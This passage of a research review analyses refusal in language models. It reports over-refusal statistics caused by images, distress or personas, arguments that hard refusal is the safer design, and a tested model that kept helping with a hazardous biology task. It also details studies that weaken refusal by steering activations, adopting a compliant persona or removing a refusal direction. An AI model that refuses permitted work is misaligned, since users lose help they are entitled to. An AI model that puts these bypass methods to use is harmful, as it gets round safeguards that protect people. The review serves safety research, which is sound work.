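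The exact values are uncertain for three reasons. Three of the models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, though the main result also held among the other ten, which answered 850. More importantly, Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and offers of safer help as non-refusals, so a model that met a harmful request by asking about the user's purpose would appear to have missed the harm. Their automatic judge also agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 replies.

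Testing whether the threshold moves requires refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older models refused a harmless task, judging whether text was offensive, more often when the prompt put less pressure on them to answer. Without matching results for harmful requests, that finding could reflect either a lower threshold or a worse ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

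The value of c also depends on which requests researchers choose. Suppose the threshold is 0, and the average reading is 1 for harmful requests and -1 for harmless ones. Then d' is 2 and c is 0. If researchers swap in milder harmless requests that average -2, d' rises to 3 and c to 0.5, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing c across contexts is therefore safe only when the requests stay the same, as they did in these experiments.

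Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided this problem by computing the evidence for each answer with a fixed rule. They asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Steering moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, while training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. The questions were not about refusal, but the results show that sensitivity and criterion can change separately inside a language model.

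In 4 of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested with reversed questions, apparent caution came mostly from a preference for the word "No". A low refusal criterion could similarly come from a habit of opening with certain phrases, without any change in how the model weighs harm.

### Whether the reading or the threshold moves

A change in c doesn't prove that an internal threshold has moved. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using a visual illusion that makes lines look longer or shorter than they are. Their simulated observers called a line long if it seemed longer than 6 cm. The illusion changed how long every line seemed, but the observers kept the same cutoff. The analysis still showed a change in c and none in d'.

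The same ambiguity applies to refusal, because adding 0.7 to every reading produces exactly the same refusals as lowering the threshold by 0.7. Telling the two apart requires further measurements. Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, used people's response times as well as their choices, and inferred that looking at happy or sad faces changed both how later faces appeared and how people decided.

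A value of c also does not prove that a model has a threshold. Suppose a model refused any request containing a word from a fixed list. If 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones contained such a word, the model would have a d' of 1.54 and a c of -0.52, the same as Qwen3-VL-2B without an image, even though it computed no graded measure of harm. Researchers can calculate d' and c from any two refusal rates, so these values describe a model's behaviour but do not identify the mechanism that produces it.

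Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request in 19 of their settings. Language models process input from left to right, so the image could not affect the activations at the request's tokens. A harm reading taken at the last of those tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by harm, would therefore be the same with or without the image. The measured threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings, which is strong evidence against a fixed threshold on that reading. A harm reading taken later might change, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

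Zhang and colleagues tested the refusal reading at the last token before the reply in five models. They used text-only requests to estimate how the chance of refusal depended on this reading, then used readings taken with an image present to predict refusals of harmless requests. In three models, the reading moved in the same direction as refusals. It predicted 56% of the observed change in refusals in one model, 81% in another, and about twice the observed change in the third. In the other two, the reading barely moved, although refusals rose by 19 and 15 percentage points.

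Context therefore seems to affect the models differently. In the first three, it changes the refusal reading itself, at least in part, which is what we would expect if the image changed the combined effect of everything that counts against refusal. In the other two, the threshold on the refusal reading may have moved, or the direction may not capture everything that controls refusal.

A steering experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B confirms that changes to the activation at this last token can affect refusal. The image raised refusals from 44 to 81 out of 100 harmless requests. Adding the average change the image made to the activation, without the image, raised them from 44 to 65. Subtracting that change when the image was present lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. A single average change at one token therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect.

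### Distress and over-refusal

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues added a statement of distress before each request without changing the request itself. The share of harmless requests that got no useful answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares include both explicit refusals and replies that comforted the user but ignored the question.

The models refused nearly all harmful requests with or without the distress. That refusal rate had little room to rise, so the replies alone can't show whether the threshold or sensitivity fell. The refusal readings rose by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen for harmless requests, but changed by only -0.04 and 0.01 for harmful ones. Distress therefore moved harmless requests slightly closer to harmful ones, which suggests a loss of sensitivity more than a lower threshold for all requests.

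That shift is too small to explain the whole effect, at least in Qwen. The readings rose by similar amounts in Qwen and Llama, but distress raised the probability of opening with a typical refusal word, relative to a typical compliance word, about 25-fold in Qwen and only about twofold in Llama. Steering against the single refusal direction barely reduced the effect in either model. Steering against the changes in 32 refusal-related features reduced it more, which suggests that the effect is spread over several directions.

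The researchers used this finding to reduce over-refusal by subtracting the average change in those features, multiplied by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen. The share of harmless distressed requests that got no useful answer fell to 7.3% in both models. The share of harmful requests that got substantial help stayed at 0% in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65.0% to 61.5%. Another method brought over-refusal in Qwen down to 2.6%, but the model then gave substantial help with 18.2% of the harmful requests. The side effects of reducing over-refusal therefore depend heavily on what the repair changes.

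Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, suggest why a general push away from refusal also makes a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks that involve sensitive text, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical or judging its sentiment. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and over-refusal directions varied from task to task. Removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusal. Corrections specific to each task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the refusals of harmful requests. But the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, so some of the difference between the directions may reflect the style of the text.

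### Personas and written reasoning

The character a model adopts is another part of its context. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was -0.18 in Llama and -0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. Steering towards this persona cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona direction afterwards restored the rate to 97%, while removing a random direction did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona prevents the model from expressing it.

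The experiment only partly supports this conclusion. The near-complete recovery came from removing the persona direction at the same layer where the researchers had added it, which mostly undoes the steering. Recovery to 86% when they removed it two layers later is better evidence. Adding the refusal direction after that layer also partly restored refusals, but adding it before did not. However, the persona could only act from the layer where they added it, so this doesn't show where a naturally arising persona would affect refusal.

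The steering also made more than half of Llama's replies incoherent or only partly usable, so most of the requests it stopped refusing still did not get proper answers. The study shows that a persona direction can strongly affect refusal, but it does not show how much an ordinary change of character moves the threshold.

A reasoning model's chain of thought also becomes part of its context. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal while controlling its chain of thought.

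| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written during steering | 94% |
| None | Written during earlier steering | 48% |

The model kept refusing most requests despite the steering when its original reasoning was kept. When the reasoning had been written under steering, it answered about half of them even after the steering stopped. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the reasoning text carry the tendency to refuse, since neither fully determined the outcome. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that refusal is not yet settled at the end of the request.

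The size of each contribution is less certain. The researchers tested one model and no harmless requests, so they could not separate sensitivity from the criterion. The model answered more requests when they removed its original reasoning, and they infer from this that the reasoning resists steering. But they did not report how often the model refuses with neither reasoning nor steering, so some of the rise from 39% to 70% may come from removing the reasoning alone.

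## Whether a graded answer is safer than a yes-or-no refusal

A model with a hard refusal threshold helps fully with a request just below the threshold and not at all with one just above it, whereas a model that gives graded answers provides less detail as the risk rises. Graded answers do less damage when the model underestimates the harm in a request, but they also give some help to people whom a stricter model would have refused.

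A graded answer, such as a general overview, is better than refusing only if the danger is concentrated in details that most people don't need. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and 10 of them mean harm. A full answer gives each of the other 90 a benefit of 1 unit and lets each of the 10 do 12 units of damage, for a total of 90 - 120 = -30. Refusing totals 0. An overview gives the 90 people 60% of the benefit. If it enables only 10% of the damage, the total is 54 - 12 = 42, which is better than refusing. If it enables 60% of the damage, the total is 54 - 72 = -18, and refusing is better.

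### Training on the safety of the output

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from hard refusals to graded answers in GPT-5. Its earlier model, o3, learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. In the paper's example, o3 fully answered one request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture but flatly refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same details. Karne found the same weakness when varying how explicit requests were.

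Safe-completion training starts with examples in which a model consults a written safety policy and then chooses one of three kinds of reply. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by

r = h × s

Here s measures safety and h measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An s of 0 means a severe violation of the policy, and an s of 1 means full compliance. A reply can get a high h by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. A detailed dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6.

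Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly obeying the policy, but training with the formula can favour a minor violation if it makes the reply helpful enough. A reply with h = 0.8 and s = 0.8 scores 0.64, slightly more than the safe overview.

The request also matters in this method. Under the policy, the model must refuse anyone who clearly states an intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. GPT-5 therefore still has to recognise some requests as malicious.

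### Results on harmless, dual-use and malicious requests

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the replies. In dual-use prompts, the intent is unclear and the information could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

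| Intent | Safety, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 | Helpfulness of safe replies, matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | similar | higher | slightly higher |
| Dual-use | higher | 9 points higher | slightly higher |
| Malicious | similar | 10 points higher | over 1 point higher on a scale of 1 to 4 |

In the fairer comparison, between matched models, the safety gain came mainly from dual-use prompts. We would expect a graded policy to help there, because a yes-or-no verdict is hardest to get right when the intent is unclear. Part of the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes from the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more informatively.

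The remaining failures were also less severe, with a smaller share of unsafe replies carrying a moderate or high risk of harm in both comparisons. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were in those two categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also safer overall on these prompts, so its serious failures must have been rarer in total, not just as a share of its unsafe replies. The evidence from the matched models is more mixed. The version with safe-completion training violated the policy slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild.

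Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of replies from the matched safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained one. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. But OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on knowledge work, and people without technical expertise may not notice when a partial answer supplies a crucial detail.

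### OpenAI's policy in 2026

OpenAI still uses graded answers. Its Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, already treated them as an alternative to refusing in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described categories of instruction "that require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, has one section on safe completions in general and another on safe completions for users under 18. A main safety measure in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is whether a reply contains disallowed material, not whether the model refused.

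OpenAI also relies on firmer limits where the stakes are high. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and planned to initially restrict the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment.

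Evidence about other laboratories is older. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it preferred replies that complied with policy and were also more helpful. They consider this similar in spirit to safe-completion, though Anthropic used a different training signal.

### Starting with a refusal and adding an alternative

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, produce a similar kind of answer by steering the model, without retraining it. Their method computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's last-token activation and the refusal direction in each layer, then averages it over all layers. It steers the reply only if the average is above zero.

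It steers along two directions. One is the refusal direction. The other is the difference between activations when the model is told to refuse with an explanation and a safe alternative, and when it is told to refuse without either. Kwon and colleagues remove the part of this second direction that overlaps with refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths after i tokens of the reply are

refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 - √(i/512))

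alternative strength = 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The reply therefore starts with a refusal strength of 1.5 and an alternative strength of 1. After 128 tokens they are 0.75 and 1.5, and at the 512-token limit they are 0 and 2. The table shows the effect on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Replies with an alternative | Alternatives that leaked harmful information | Replies with a safe alternative |
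|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

With steering, Llama gave far more safe alternatives, but also more unsafe ones. Multiplying the first two columns shows that replies with a leaking alternative rose from about 2% to 13% of all replies. Some of those replies might have been harmful without steering too, because the measure leaves out harmful answers that offer no alternative. Qwen already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, and steering slightly reduced its share of safe ones.

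The refusal component limited the leaks. When Kwon and colleagues steered Llama only towards offering alternatives, 24.9% of the alternatives leaked harmful information. The order of the two components seems to matter less for refusing. When the researchers reversed the schedule, so that the push towards refusal grew during the reply, Llama refused every request in two test sets but offered alternatives less often.

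ALTSTEER mainly changes how a model refuses, and does little about dangerous requests the model would have answered. Its trigger, a refusal reading, missed about 24% of harmful requests in Llama and 19% in Qwen. Llama's refusal rate stayed within about one percentage point of its original level on all four sets. The method also had little effect on harmless requests, including mathematics problems.

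A simpler approach let the model refuse as usual, then asked it to rewrite any bare refusal with a safe guideline. With Llama, this produced more replies that combined a refusal with an alternative on three of the four sets and tied on the fourth, but it took an average of 1.6 model calls per request instead of one. A developer can therefore keep a yes-or-no decision and still make the refusal useful.

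### The case for hard refusal

A partial answer is harder to audit than a flat refusal, because the auditor must judge how much each detail would help someone do harm, not just confirm that the reply gives no help. In Kwon and colleagues' validation, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters on 99.0% of judgements about whether a reply refused, but on 91.3% of judgements about whether it gave a constructive alternative. The measured rate of leaks also depended on the judge. GPT-4o found harmful information in 7.7% of Llama's replies, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini found it in 15.8%.

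A partial answer can also help with a dangerous task even if it omits the most dangerous part. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off. On one hazardous task, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and went on helping, and SecureBio warns that such help could still transfer to harmful inputs. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

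This behaviour may have been unrelated to safe-completion training, but it shows that a reply can look safe when judged by its contents and still convey a dangerous method. Someone could also combine several partial answers into a complete one.

### Training refusal to survive disturbance

Hard refusal is useful only if it is reliable, and a model that depends on one refusal direction can fail when something suppresses it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing that direction from their activations:

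h' = h - m(r · h)r

Here h is an activation, r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and m is 1 when the method removes the direction and 0 otherwise. The method chooses each layer with probability p, and then each token within a chosen layer with probability p. At the preferred setting of p = 0.5, it removes the direction about a quarter of the time, and the model has to learn to refuse from the remaining information. Some training examples also begin partway through a harmful reply, so that the model learns to stop and refuse.

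When Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the original Llama-3-8B, it answered 92.5% of harmful requests. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced this only to 83.5%, while their method reduced it to 0.2%. In Gemma-7B the rate fell from 78.9% to zero, but in Llama-2-7B it fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. The method also made most kinds of disguised request much less successful. The clearest exception was one disguise for which the rate of harmful answers fell only from 86.5% to 73.5% in Mistral-7B, compared with a fall from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama 3.

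Over-refusal rose as Xie and colleagues removed the direction more often. The table gives results for Llama 3 from a separate comparison of settings, so the figure at 0.5 differs slightly from the main result.

| Setting p | Harmful requests answered with the direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% |

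Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 prevented most of the failures and increased over-refusal by five points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased over-refusal by another 21 points but prevented few further failures, much like lowering an already strict refusal threshold.

The drawbacks also varied between models. Over-refusal was lower than with ordinary refusal training in both Llama models and in Mistral, where it was 8.5% instead of 33.0%, but higher in Gemma, where it was 30.5% instead of 20.0%. Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the original models, so the training's full effect on over-refusal is unclear. Scores on a test of conversation quality fell in all four models. In Llama 3, the score dropped from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, although ordinary refusal training also lowered it, to 6.3.

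### What the mechanism implies for the choice

If a model refuses when a single harm reading crosses a threshold, the case for graded answers is strongest when the reading is middling. A small error there can turn a refusal into full help, but would only slightly change the amount of detail in a graded answer. However, about half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered in Karne's experiment had readings typical of ordinary requests, and a model that set its level of detail by the harm reading would answer those in full.

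If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model may already have the information it needs to refuse. That is a reason to repair the link between the steps, as *HARC* does, or to make refusal harder to disturb, as Xie and colleagues do. But a model could also use that information to leave dangerous details out of its answer, so the separation does not rule out graded answers.

If refusal combines many specific features, a model may be able to tell which part of a request is dangerous. It could then help with the rest, which favours graded answers. But if the model fails to recognise a dangerous combination, such as bleach and ammonia, it would give the harmful information under either policy.

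Safe-completion training penalises harmful details in the reply, so it could also teach a model to detect, while writing, danger that it missed in the request. *HARC*'s finding that harm readings can rise during a reply makes this plausible, but Yuan and colleagues measured only replies, so they can't show whether GPT-5 works this way.

We could understand the mechanism completely and still not know how much damage a partial answer can do. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods, which probably adds little to what a thief could easily find out. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the harm from even a little help could outweigh the benefit to everyone else who asks.
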